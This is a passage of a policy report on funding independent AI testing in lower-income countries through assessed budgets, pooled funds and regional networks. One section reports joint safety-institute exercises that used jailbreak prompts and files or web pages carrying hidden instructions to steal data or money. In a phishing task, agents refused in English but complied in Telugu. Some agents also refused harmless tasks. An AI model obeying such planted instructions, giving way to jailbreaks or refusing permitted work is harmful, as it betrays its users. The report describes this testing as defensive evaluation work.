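The OpenAI proposal was narrower than its comparison to the IAEA suggests. It would have the agency concentrate on threats to human existence and leave to individual countries matters such as what an AI may say. Such an agency might prevent a catastrophe in Malawi along with everywhere else, but it would not test the chatbots that Malawi's nurses use.

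Trager and colleagues suggested a different division of labour in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would check whether each country regulates its own AI companies properly and certify those that do. Members would refuse certain imports from countries that failed. This would give importing countries some influence, because a developer's home government would have a reason to let inspectors in.

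### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can keep track of enriched uranium because it is hard to make and can be weighed. They could not track an AI model in the same way, because anyone who has the model file can copy it without reducing the original. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the GPUs that train large models, which are expensive and come from a few factories. Counting these chips could help verify a limit on training, but it would not show how the finished model behaves when it is used to treat patients.

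Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it appears. Companies own many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and their governments require them by law to admit the inspectors. A government could require the same of an AI laboratory.

Getting the necessary governments to agree to AI inspection would be difficult. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept full inspection, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, only volunteer some civilian sites. Those five benefit greatly because the arrangement restrains other countries. AI inspection would instead fall mainly on the United States and China, which have the most capable models. Their governments would have to open their own companies' secrets to inspectors from countries that have little comparable to inspect.

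Nuclear inspectors also know what to look for, because member states agree that a secret bomb programme is a violation, even if they argue over the evidence. They have no such agreement on what a chatbot should say about religion, abortion or an opposition party, so a global inspectorate that tried to settle those questions would probably need many years to agree on definitions.

Inspections also need the host country's consent, which funding cannot replace. The IAEA stopped all its field verification in Iran in February 2026, as Grossi told the board that June (IAEA, 2026). The agency still had its inspectors and its assessed budget, but it could not send anyone into an Iranian plant.

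These objections are strong enough that lower-income countries should not wait for an AI inspectorate. But they apply to the inspection powers, and much less to raising money through assessed shares.

### Assessed money without inspection powers

There is a precedent for funding monitoring jointly without the power to inspect. The treaty that bans nuclear test explosions has never entered into force, so its organisation in Vienna cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site. The organisation's members still pay assessed contributions, about $130 million a year, for a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions from a distance. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

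An AI testing body could likewise work from outside, without any developer having to admit an inspector. It could query models that companies sell, download open-weight models, and test products that member governments have bought.

Suppose such a body had a budget of $50 million and used the IAEA's base rates. Small testing units in 130 lower-income countries would cost $32.5 million, at $250,000 each. The remaining $17.5 million could pay for shared test sets, computing and a central team.

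| Yearly contribution to a $50 million budget | All IAEA members pay | Without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $12.5 million | None |
| China | $9.6 million | None |
| Germany | $2.7 million | $4.9 million |
| Uganda | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Malawi | $1,500 | $2,700 |

Malawi would get a $250,000 unit for a few thousand dollars, even if the two largest contributors stayed out. The scheme's weak point is that Germany and the other rich members would have to be willing to pay for it. They can already read their own institutes' reports, and they have just refused the IAEA an increase to cover inflation. There is a precedent in the fund that helps poorer countries carry out the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. It also depends on assessed contributions from richer countries, but those countries had first agreed on a treaty with a clear goal.

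Such a body would also need better rules on independence than the IAEA has, because governments would help set its budget and also buy many of the products it tested. Members could set the total budget and leave the choice of tests to a technical panel, so that a health minister could not vote down a test of her own ministry's chatbot.

The IAEA is a poor model for publishing results. It gives the public a yearly summary and shares most of the detail on individual countries only with governments, partly to protect industrial and security secrets. But a nurse in Lilongwe needs to know which product failed and on what question. The founding agreement should therefore require the body to publish its results by default, with a short list of exceptions such as instructions for making a weapon. No member should be able to add to that list while a report is awaiting publication.

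## Pooled funds

A pooled fund takes money from several contributors and allocates it under common rules. It can open as soon as a few donors agree on its purpose because, unlike an assessed budget, it doesn't need a treaty. UN Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a pooled fund for AI with a target of $3 billion. One percent of that would pay for 28 small testing units for four years. But nobody has set up the fund yet, and his plan for it does not include testing AI models.

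### From pledge to audit

Money usually goes through a pooled fund in six steps:

1. **Pledge.** A donor announces a sum, often for three years. This is normally a political promise, not a debt.
2. **Payment.** The donor signs an agreement with the body that holds the money and pays in instalments, often after its parliament approves each one.
3. **Allocation.** A board or steering committee divides the money among countries or subjects.
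4. **Technical review.** Outside specialists read the proposals and send weak ones back.
5. **Disbursement.** The fund pays recipients in stages, sometimes only after they meet a target.
6. **Audit.** Auditors check how the recipients spent the money.

UN pooled funds usually give 1% to the body that holds the money, and UN agencies typically add 7% to project costs for overhead. If donors pledged $100 million and paid $85 million of it, about $78.6 million would be left for projects.

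The UN already has a small fund of this kind, the Digital Cooperation Fund, which opened in 2023. It had received $8.6 million by the end of 2025, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Donors paid $7.2 million of this by the end of 2024 and only $1.4 million in 2025, when three of the twelve donors contributed (the Gates Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Switzerland).

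The Digital Cooperation Fund had transferred $5.7 million, all to four UN bodies. Its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), describes AI projects that supported the creation of the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance, but did not include testing models. Organisations outside the UN can join a project, but they must bring their own money and cannot vote on decisions. A testing unit in Lilongwe could therefore be a partner but not receive a grant.

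### The proposed Global Fund for AI

In 2024 Guterres's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments then asked him for voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity, and he answered in July 2025 with the United Nations report that also suggested a contribution from technology platforms. It sorts countries into five tiers:

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely source of money |
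|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, few specialists, usually no workable AI strategy | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
| 1: AI experimenters | Some computing in universities or government, first pilot projects | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres, new companies, a strategy in use | A mix of grants, development banks and private money |
| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use across public services and business | The same mix, with more private money |
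| 4: AI developers | Able to train large models | Private investors |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and some tier 1 countries, because they are the least likely to attract private investment. Guterres wants each country to reach a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning basic skills, computing, data and models, plus a national strategy and links to other countries. He expects this minimum to be about the same size everywhere at first. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years.

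A steering committee that includes donors, UN bodies and recipients would guide the fund's decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a voice without letting commercial interests dominate. The fund would publish contributions and decisions but report spending only as a total. The public might therefore know that a country had won a grant but not how much of it went to testing.

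The fund would also close once it had met its goals. This makes sense for building a data centre or writing a strategy, but after the fund has closed, companies will keep releasing new models that need testing.

### Testing is missing from the list

The report uses "evaluation" in the usual development-aid sense of checking whether the fund's own projects worked. Readers could easily mistake this for a promise to test AI. The minimum capacity includes the conditions for "safe experimentation" and training for regulators. A country could argue that either covers a testing unit, but it would have to do so in its application because the report never lists a test of a model or product among the things the fund would buy.

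Guterres recommends that tier 0 countries set up a national AI centre. This would be the obvious place for testers, but the centre would also manage shared computing and help other institutions adopt AI. If the testers found that a product the centre was promoting gave dangerous advice, its director would have a conflict of interest. The testers would therefore need their own budget and the right to publish without the director's approval.

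Later statements have not changed the list much. In February 2026, Guterres called for $3 billion to build skills, data, affordable computing and "inclusive ecosystems", according to UN India. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a common framework for testing frontier models separately from a voluntary trust fund for computing and data, so a government could follow it and agree on testing methods without settling how to fund the testers.

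Guterres came closer to connecting the two at a November summit on AI safety in Barbados. He said the meeting could help every country test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He did not promise a share of the fund for this testing.

### What 1% would buy

One percent of the proposed fund is $10 million to $30 million. The table compares this amount with the three illustrative budgets from earlier, including set-up costs.

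| | 1% of $1 billion | 1% of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Small national units, each for four years | 9 | 28 |
| Full national institutes | One for about three years | Two for four years |
| Regional institute | About ten months | Almost three years |

The small units best suit a fund aimed at the poorest countries. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. A small unit in each would cost about $97 million over four years, or just over 3% of a $3 billion fund. That would be almost 10% of a $1 billion fund, and other ministries would reasonably ask what they were giving up.

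The fund could also reduce its share each year so that the units can continue after it closes. If it paid the set-up cost and then 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the yearly budget, each unit would cost it $675,000 instead of $1.05 million. The fund could then start 44 units with $30 million. Malawi would have to pay $62,500 in the second year, rising to the full $250,000 in the fifth, so its finance ministry should commit to this before its unit hires any engineers.

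Free computing would be much less useful to these units, because rented computing is only 2% of the small unit's budget. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of GPUs that several countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A shared pool would help more with building local models, which is presumably its main purpose.

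### Payment by results, bonds and debt swaps

Guterres suggests that the fund pay countries as they reach agreed milestones. Paying a testing unit for each product it approves would give it a reason to approve more, and paying for each failure it discovers would encourage it to exaggerate. It would be safer to pay the unit for running the planned tests, repeating an earlier test, having outside graders check a sample and publishing the results on time.

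The fund should not tie the whole payment to milestones. The small unit spends $162,000 a year on staff and overhead and $88,000 on everything else. The fund could guarantee the $162,000 and tie the $88,000 to milestones. Otherwise, if a report were two months late, perhaps because a company had withdrawn a model, the unit might be unable to pay the people writing it.

The report's second idea comes from vaccine funding. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, wanted to spend a lot at once, but its donors preferred to pay slowly. Through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, donors signed legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges, Gavi received the proceeds, and the donors' payments later repaid the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the facility's first five years.

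Suppose donors pledged $10 million a year for 20 years, enough to run the regional institute. At 4% interest, investors would pay about $136 million today for those payments. Having the money upfront would be useful for vaccinating children who are at risk now, or for building a data centre. But an institute that mostly pays salaries needs $10 million each year, and if it sold the pledges it would give up $64 million of the $200 million promised. Testers would do better to ask for the binding 20-year pledge without the bond.

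Guterres also mentions debt relief. A creditor could cancel $1 million that Malawi owes in dollars if Malawi spent the equivalent in kwacha on a testing unit over four years. The unit could pay local salaries in kwacha, and the creditor might prefer this to holding a loan it doesn't expect to be repaid. But the money would come out of the national budget, so the unit would depend on the finance ministry to release it.

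Another proposal would match countries with companies that offer free or cheap services, including computing credits, in exchange for access to new markets and talent. This could help a university train students, but for evaluators it would raise the same problem as provider credits.

### Where the fund stands in December 2026

The United Nations progress tracker *Objective 5.9* marks the request for financing options as completed because Guterres submitted his report. The milestone did not include setting up a fund. After submitting the report, Guterres told governments that he would soon begin consultations on establishing a fund, according to the United Nations text of his remarks.

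In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a wider agreement on digital development. The Group of 77 wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity, while the EU and others preferred to keep to existing processes. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, judged that the agreement mostly kept to existing processes. The agreement created no AI fund, but it invited the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to set up a task force on gaps in financing for digital development as a whole, which is to report in 2027 (ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*).

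Guterres called for the $3 billion fund two months later, at the AI summit in New Delhi. He said the sum was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true of giants such as Amazon, but no company has to contribute.

In July, António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the Global AI Fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. On 23 November, allAfrica still described the fund as something he "has proposed". The Barbados summit ended with a call for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity. No donor appears to have publicly committed money to the fund, and the General Assembly does not appear to have established it.

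The proposal will lose its main advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor may take it up, but the United States is unlikely to help. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An American official could oppose global regulation of AI and still support a fund that gives grants, but a ministry should not count on money from the fund in its 2027 budget.

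### Other large announcements

The proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund is twenty times Guterres's $3 billion target, and 0.1% of it would fund six regional institutes for a year. But the July 2025 report warned that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Even if the fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from it or from the other recent announcements.

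The African Development Bank's AI 10 Billion Initiative is also named after the sum it is meant to mobilise. China has taken a different approach with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). None of the three appears to have published a budget for independent testing.

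A country that joins one of these bodies could ask for such a budget before the rules are settled. It should also ask whether a unit paid by the Chinese organisation could publish damaging test results about a Chinese model, and whether a unit paid with American money could do so about an American one.

### The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria

Guterres's main model is the Global Fund, a health fund that has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and has worked in over 100 countries.

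Donors make pledges every three years, and the board then sets the amount available. The board includes donor and recipient governments, charities, companies, foundations and people affected by the diseases. Each country's allocation depends mainly on how much disease it has and how poor it is. A national committee of officials, charities and patients writes the application, and an independent panel of specialists reviews it. The fund pays in stages as the country meets targets, such as the number of people receiving HIV treatment. Local agents check the figures, and an inspector general investigates fraud.

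Much of this would transfer to AI. Specialist reviewers could reject a poor test design, and an inspector could check whether a unit had hired the native speakers it claimed. The national committee would transfer less well, because it would probably include the health ministry whose chatbot the unit wanted to test. Units should be able to apply without the committee's approval.

The targets would also need more thought. A clinic can count the patients who take a pill because doctors know that the pill works. A donor would learn very little about whether anyone is safer from the number of AI tests, since a unit could run thousands of easy ones. It would be better to measure what happened after a test, such as a ministry changing a contract or a supplier fixing a fault, although the testers don't control either.

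Even a successful pool can be vulnerable to shortfalls in donor funding. In 2025 the fund cut $1.43 billion from grants already running because it could not count on donors to pay everything they had pledged. At its pledging summit that November, it raised $11.34 billion against a target of $18 billion. The United States pledged $4.6 billion, about 40% of the total raised.

The board then approved $10.78 billion for its 2026–2028 allocations (Djoko Kamgain, *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*). The previous round gave countries about $13.1 billion, so the new one is roughly 18% smaller. Ibrahim concludes in *The Global Fund at a Crossroads* that the new money is substantial but not enough to continue as before. *54th Global Fund Board meeting*, an editorial from the same publisher, Aidspan, expresses concern that the fund is moving risk onto African countries as aid shrinks.

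The board set aside $260 million, about 2% of the new budget, for "catalytic investments", which pay for shared priorities that national grants tend to neglect. It endorsed more of these priorities than it could afford, and the United States reportedly did not support the decision. Test sets shared by several countries would probably belong in a category like this, and they too could win the board's approval but get no money.

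Even with the cuts, the countries the fund supports put more than a million additional people on HIV treatment and sustained tuberculosis treatment, according to Cullinan's *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* (2026). The fund estimates that its partnership has helped save 72 million lives since 2002 (The Global Fund, *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services*, 2026). The exact number is uncertain because such estimates depend on a model of what would have happened otherwise, but the benefit is clearly very large.

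A country may be able to protect its HIV clinics by moving money from elsewhere in the health budget. A new AI testing unit would have fewer defenders. If its grant fell by 18%, it would lose $45,000 a year, more than the salary of one of its two engineers.

### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

Without help, China and India were reluctant to give up the cheap refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to create a fund that would pay developing countries the extra cost of switching.

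The fund's richer members owe shares based on the UN scale of assessments, and developing countries owe nothing. All the members agree on a total every three years. For 2024–2026 it was $965 million, or about $320 million a year. Some former Soviet states were in arrears for long periods, but the fund has operated for more than three decades without having to persuade each donor to contribute voluntarily.

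The executive committee of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and a majority of each group, so donor countries cannot outvote recipients. For an AI testing fund, this would be better than a steering committee that gives larger donors more influence.

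The fund pays for large projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory, and releases later instalments after checking how much of the chemical the country still uses. It also pays for staff in national ozone offices, who collect data on imports, run the licensing system and train customs officers. More than 140 developing countries receive this support, which has been at least $60,000 a year since 2022. A small country qualifies even if it has no factory to convert.

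This is the closest precedent for paying a few testers in every poor country. A grant of $60,000 would cover half of the small unit's salaries, and the country wouldn't have to win a competition to keep the grant. Offices that stay open for years also build up knowledge, which the African evaluation teams on short grants have struggled to do.

An AI tester's job is politically harder than an ozone officer's, though. An ozone officer measures tonnes of a listed chemical that the government has already agreed to use less of. An AI tester may have to announce that the government bought a bad product. If the grant goes through the ministry that bought the product, the minister can delay the tester's pay, so the fund should pay the testing unit directly.

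The Montreal Protocol also gave countries strong reasons to cooperate. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, and some of the companies that made those chemicals could profit from selling the replacements. Governments have no similar agreement on AI. A voluntary fund could copy the ozone fund's equal vote and guaranteed staff grants now, but it could not copy the assessed contributions until rich countries agreed to them.

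### How a testing fund could go wrong

**Donors may not pay what they pledge.** In 2014 the United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. The United States had paid $1 billion by early 2017, when a new administration stopped the payments. At a 2026 forum on pooled funding, the Dutch ambassador urged UN member states to meet the commitments they had already made, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (2026).

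A testing fund can protect its recipients by promising only money it already holds. With $10 million in the bank, it could sign at most nine four-year grants for small units. It would start more slowly than a fund that spends against pledges, but recipients would not have to lay off engineers if a European parliament withdrew its pledge.

**A new fund may duplicate existing ones.** Guterres's own report lists duplication and competition between funds among the risks. Some governments raised the same concern about a proposed AI fellowship for officials during the December 2025 negotiations, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

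The objection is strong against another general fund for AI skills and computing, but weak against money for independent testing, which hardly anyone provides. Still, testing doesn't need its own fund with a new board and secretariat. A development bank or the Digital Cooperation Fund could add a testing budget to its existing work. The Digital Cooperation Fund would first have to change its rules to allow it to pay organisations outside the UN. It would also need far more money, because its entire 2025 income would have paid for fewer than six small units for one year.

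**The money may arrive late.** The Digital Cooperation Fund had passed on only 39% of its donors' contributions by the end of 2024, and 66% a year later. Some of the balance may have belonged to multi-year projects, so this doesn't prove poor management. But a ministry about to buy a chatbot can't wait a year for a review panel. A testing fund could keep a small reserve for urgent tests, from which staff could approve grants of, say, $50,000 within two weeks, while the panel reviews larger grants.

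**Donors may still choose the tests.** Pooling hides which donor's money paid for which test, but a donor that supplies 40% of the money can get the tests it wants by threatening to leave. Donors can also earmark their contributions for a preferred subject, which turns the pool back into a set of separate grants.

A fund could refuse earmarked money for its testing budget and cap each donor at a quarter of the total. If one donor offers $10 million and the others together offer $6 million, the fund could then accept only $2 million from the large donor, leaving it with $8 million instead of $16 million. The fund could reasonably let a foundation with no stake in AI exceed the cap, but not a company whose models the units test.

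## Networks and regional institutes that share the work

A testing unit with $250,000 a year cannot examine every AI product its country imports, but much of its work overlaps with that of its neighbours. If fifteen countries use the same chatbot, one can run the long general test while the others check only what differs in their own countries. In a network, institutes divide the testing this way and share methods and results.

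### How much sharing saves

Suppose a full evaluation costs F, each country's local supplement costs L, and N countries take part.

testing separately = N × F

testing together = F + N × L

If F is $200,000, L is $20,000 and N is 15, separate testing costs $3 million and shared testing costs $500,000. F is roughly the annual cost of the worked example. At the pay rates assumed there, L pays for four months of an engineer's time and 1,250 hours of work by native speakers.

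Each country pays F/N + L, or about $33,300. Doubling the membership to 30 lowers this only to $26,700, because every new member still does its own local testing. Halving L, the cost of that testing, lowers it to $23,300. A network that already has fifteen members should therefore put more effort into making local testing cheaper, for example by sharing prompt templates and scoring guides, than into recruiting.

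The saving shrinks as more of the test has to be local:

| Local supplement, per country | Shared cost for 15 countries | Saving compared with $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| $50,000 | $950,000 | $2.05 million |
| $100,000 | $1.7 million | $1.3 million |
| $186,667 | $3 million | None |
| $200,000 | $3.2 million | A loss of $200,000 |

Sharing breaks even when L = F × (1 − 1/N), where L is the cost of the local part in each country, F is the cost of a full test and N is the number of countries. Two countries save money only if the local part costs less than half as much as the full test. Fifteen countries can save money even when most of the test is local, provided they use the same product. If they fall into five groups that each need a separate full evaluation, the total is $1.3 million, still less than half the cost of working alone.

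### What a network still needs money for

If Zambia pays for the full evaluation alone, it spends $220,000 and each of the other members spends $20,000, so every government has a reason to wait for another to go first. The members could split the bill equally or take turns. A pooled fund could also pay F and leave each country to pay L, which would be a good use of a small fund because one grant would serve every member.

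A network also needs a coordinator, secure storage for the test questions and paid access to the models. Allowing $100,000 for these raises the shared cost in the example to $600,000. Members can supply much of the rest as staff time, but a unit with two engineers would have to take that time from its other work.

### The international network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's founding statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI.

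In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, mentions no common budget. The members appear to pay for their own staff and computing, so a poor country that joined would still have to find money for its testers. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that each government also decides what its institute is for. This makes it hard to assign any member a fixed share of the work.

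In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper records. The French institute separately advised evaluators with little money to identify the decision a test will inform, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. A small unit advising a ministry on a purchase could adopt this approach immediately.

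The members plan to work next on good practice for testing agents. However, Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one on agents in July 2025. Guidance helps a new institute, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests the institute has to run.

### What the joint exercises tested

Two of the exercises show how members divide the work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of chatbot safeguards from early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the later test of agents. In both exercises, Singapore ran the main multilingual tests while other members translated material and scored answers.

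| | Language exercise | Agent exercise: fraud and data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Models tested** | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | A large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed |
| **Languages** | Ten, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay | Nine, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi |
| **Material** | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools per language |
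| **Scoring** | People and one automated judge | People and two automated judges |
| **Average pass rates, by human scoring** | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |

The prompts in the language exercise covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Jailbreak protection was usually the weakest, and for at least one model, only about half the answers to jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable.

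In the agent exercise, some tasks were explicit requests for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, a careless agent could do damage by accident, for example by posting a list of tweets that included a password.

Agents failed not only when they behaved dangerously but also when they refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools, so their low pass rates do not mean that they behaved dangerously more than half the time. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. The French team recommended reporting each kind of task separately, which would show a ministry whether a product was dangerous or just ineffective.

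The exercise also showed why local contributions matter. One of Kenya's ten tasks asked the agent to pose as a Safaricom employee and send a customer a false link for changing an M-Pesa PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. The scenario needed only a few changes to be useful in India. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced Safaricom and M-Pesa with Airtel and Airtel Money.

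Other material did not transfer as well. The Canadian institute, which scored the Cantonese answers, found that one copyright question had a false premise under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was already out of copyright there. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough. Translating an agent's tools is even harder, because changing a name in the task but not in the tool can make the tool fail.

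In a separate part of the agent exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU tested hacking skills by giving two open-weight models ten attempts at each task. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, and allowing more than a million tokens per attempt brought almost no additional successes. A smaller institute could halve its bill by using five attempts instead of ten, but it should first check that these results hold for current models, which may make better use of the extra tokens.

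### Automated judges in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu

Human scoring limits how much a network can test. Running two agents on 156 tasks produces 312 records per language, and if each record takes ten minutes to read, one person needs 52 hours to read them all. An automated judge costs less, but it is useful only if its verdicts are good.

In the language exercise, the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Kiswahili was among the four languages with a disagreement rate of 5% or less, but the judge still made odd mistakes in it, such as recording no refusal for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

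Disagreement was much higher for agents. As a simple benchmark, the last column of the table shows how often a judge would disagree with people if it always answered "fail".

| Language | Larger judge | Smaller judge | Always answering "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | About 16% | About 25% | About 40% |
| Hindi | About 26% | About 48% | About 37% |
| Kiswahili | 37.7% | 41.6% | About 35% |
| Telugu | 35% to 40% | 35% to 40% | About 23% |

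The English and Hindi rates for the judges are averages of the results for fraud and data leaks. The final column is the average human pass rate of the two agents. It is approximate because Seah and colleagues calculated pass rates over all tasks but calculated disagreement rates only over the tasks that people could judge.

Both judges did much better in English than a baseline that always answers "fail", but neither did in Kiswahili or Telugu. They also tended to be more lenient than people, which is more dangerous than being too strict when a health ministry is deciding whether to buy. In English, the smaller judge correctly failed an agent that had helped with a payment scam, but it passed the same behaviour in Telugu. Its developer says it supports only English, so some of this was predictable.

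The rise in Kiswahili from at most 5% to around 40% probably has several causes. The judges were different models, and an agent's long record of actions is harder to assess than a single answer. Human scorers in the language exercise could also see the automated verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. For the agent exercise, Singapore's team kept the human and automated verdicts separate.

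Newer judges may do much better, so these figures are not a reason to give up on automated scoring. But a network should compare each new judge's scores with human scores in every language before relying on it. If two people each scored 200 records at ten minutes per record, the check would take about 67 hours and cost $533 at the $8 an hour assumed earlier.

### Why a member cannot simply reuse the results

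The formula works only if the other countries can use the full evaluation, but neither exercise helps a ministry much in choosing a product. Vij and colleagues name their two models but not which scored 85.1% and which 73.7%, and Seah and colleagues do not name their models at all. These omissions were reasonable for exercises meant to improve methods, but a network meant to save its members money would have to name each product and version, at least to the members, just as drug regulators need the full assessment before they can rely on it.

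Scores from different teams also have to be comparable. On the 13 fraud tasks that contained hidden instructions, the larger agent passed 31% in English, 8% in Mandarin and 100% in Kiswahili. The agent's behaviour may explain part of this range, but differences in translation and in how people scored the results likely contributed too. The Korean team in the language exercise found that the same reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading.

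A cheap remedy is to have every team score the same 100 English records before starting on its own language. For fifteen countries, this would take 250 hours and cost $2,000 at $8 an hour. Teams that disagreed could then settle what counts as a pass before scoring thousands of answers.

A network's language coverage also depends on which languages its members' staff happen to speak. Canada's institute handled Telugu and Singapore's handled Hindi, because India isn't a member. If Canada left, the network would need new testers for Telugu and Cantonese. Nobody in the exercises tested Hausa, Amharic or Bengali.

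### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Research and civil society groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Digital Futures Lab led the launch. The other founding partners are the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon and that civil society groups can see failures that laboratory tests miss.

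The network announced five projects for its first year, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026):

- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in incident reports
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools in health systems meet clinicians' needs

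The health and procurement projects are closer to the needs of a ministry in Lilongwe than most of the international network's work. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what a test of a health chatbot should cover. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss an emergency. Once testers in one country have recorded that phrase, testers in other countries know to ask for the equivalent in their own languages.

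These were plans, and Digital Watch's summary of the launch gives no budget or source of core funding for the network. According to the summary, Microsoft committed to investing in infrastructure and sharing data, which could help with multilingual tests but would also make the network depend on a company whose products it may want to assess. The Global Center on AI Governance lists Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation among its research partners. That doesn't mean they fund the network or influence its findings, but the network should publish its members' funding from AI companies alongside each test. In May the network announced a Global South AI Safety Report on how organisations build, use and maintain AI systems and the risks that arise, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32*.

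A civil society network can criticise a purchase that a government institute might prefer not to discuss, but it cannot order a hospital to open its records or require a company to keep a model version available. A ministry could give the network those rights by contract, and the network's procurement guidance could include a template clause for this.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, warned at the launch that several networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China and through the United Nations. He called on them to coordinate and focus on problems that need work across borders. Having several networks at once is a serious problem for small units. If four networks each took up three weeks of an engineer's time a year, they would use about an eighth of the engineering time of a two-engineer unit.

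### Plans for Africa, Southeast Asia and the United Nations

In 2025, researchers proposed an African AI safety institute and test sets for at least 25 African languages. Like the African Medicines Agency, the institute could give opinions without licensing anything, but matching that agency's staff costs would make it expensive. It could start more cheaply with staff seconded from Kenya's institute and from groups such as Masakhane.

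Southeast Asian governments also agreed in 2025 to set up an AI safety network through their regional association, ASEAN. Singapore's membership is an advantage, because its institute has already run the joint exercises and tested models in Malay. Funding may be harder to arrange, because ASEAN's eleven members contribute equal amounts to its secretariat. If they funded a $10 million institute this way, Laos and Singapore would each pay $909,000, more than three times the cost of a small national unit. Equal shares would better suit a modest coordinating office, because at $500,000 a year each member would owe about $45,000. Singapore could then pay for the expensive tests separately, as long as the other members kept a say in what it tested.

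In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body recommended a different kind of network, made up of UN-affiliated centres that would offer training, computing and data. Local testers could use these centres to learn and to get access to machines, but they would need their own budget and the right to publish, as they would in the national AI centres that Guterres proposed.

Before joining any of these arrangements, a government should ask who employs the testers, who will pay them in the third year, and whether it will receive the test questions and answers as well as a summary. It should also ask to see one completed test.

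### One regional institute or many small units

For one year, $10 million could fund either one regional institute or 40 small national units. A third option is to spend $3 million on a central hub the size of the national institute budgeted earlier and $7 million on 28 small units.

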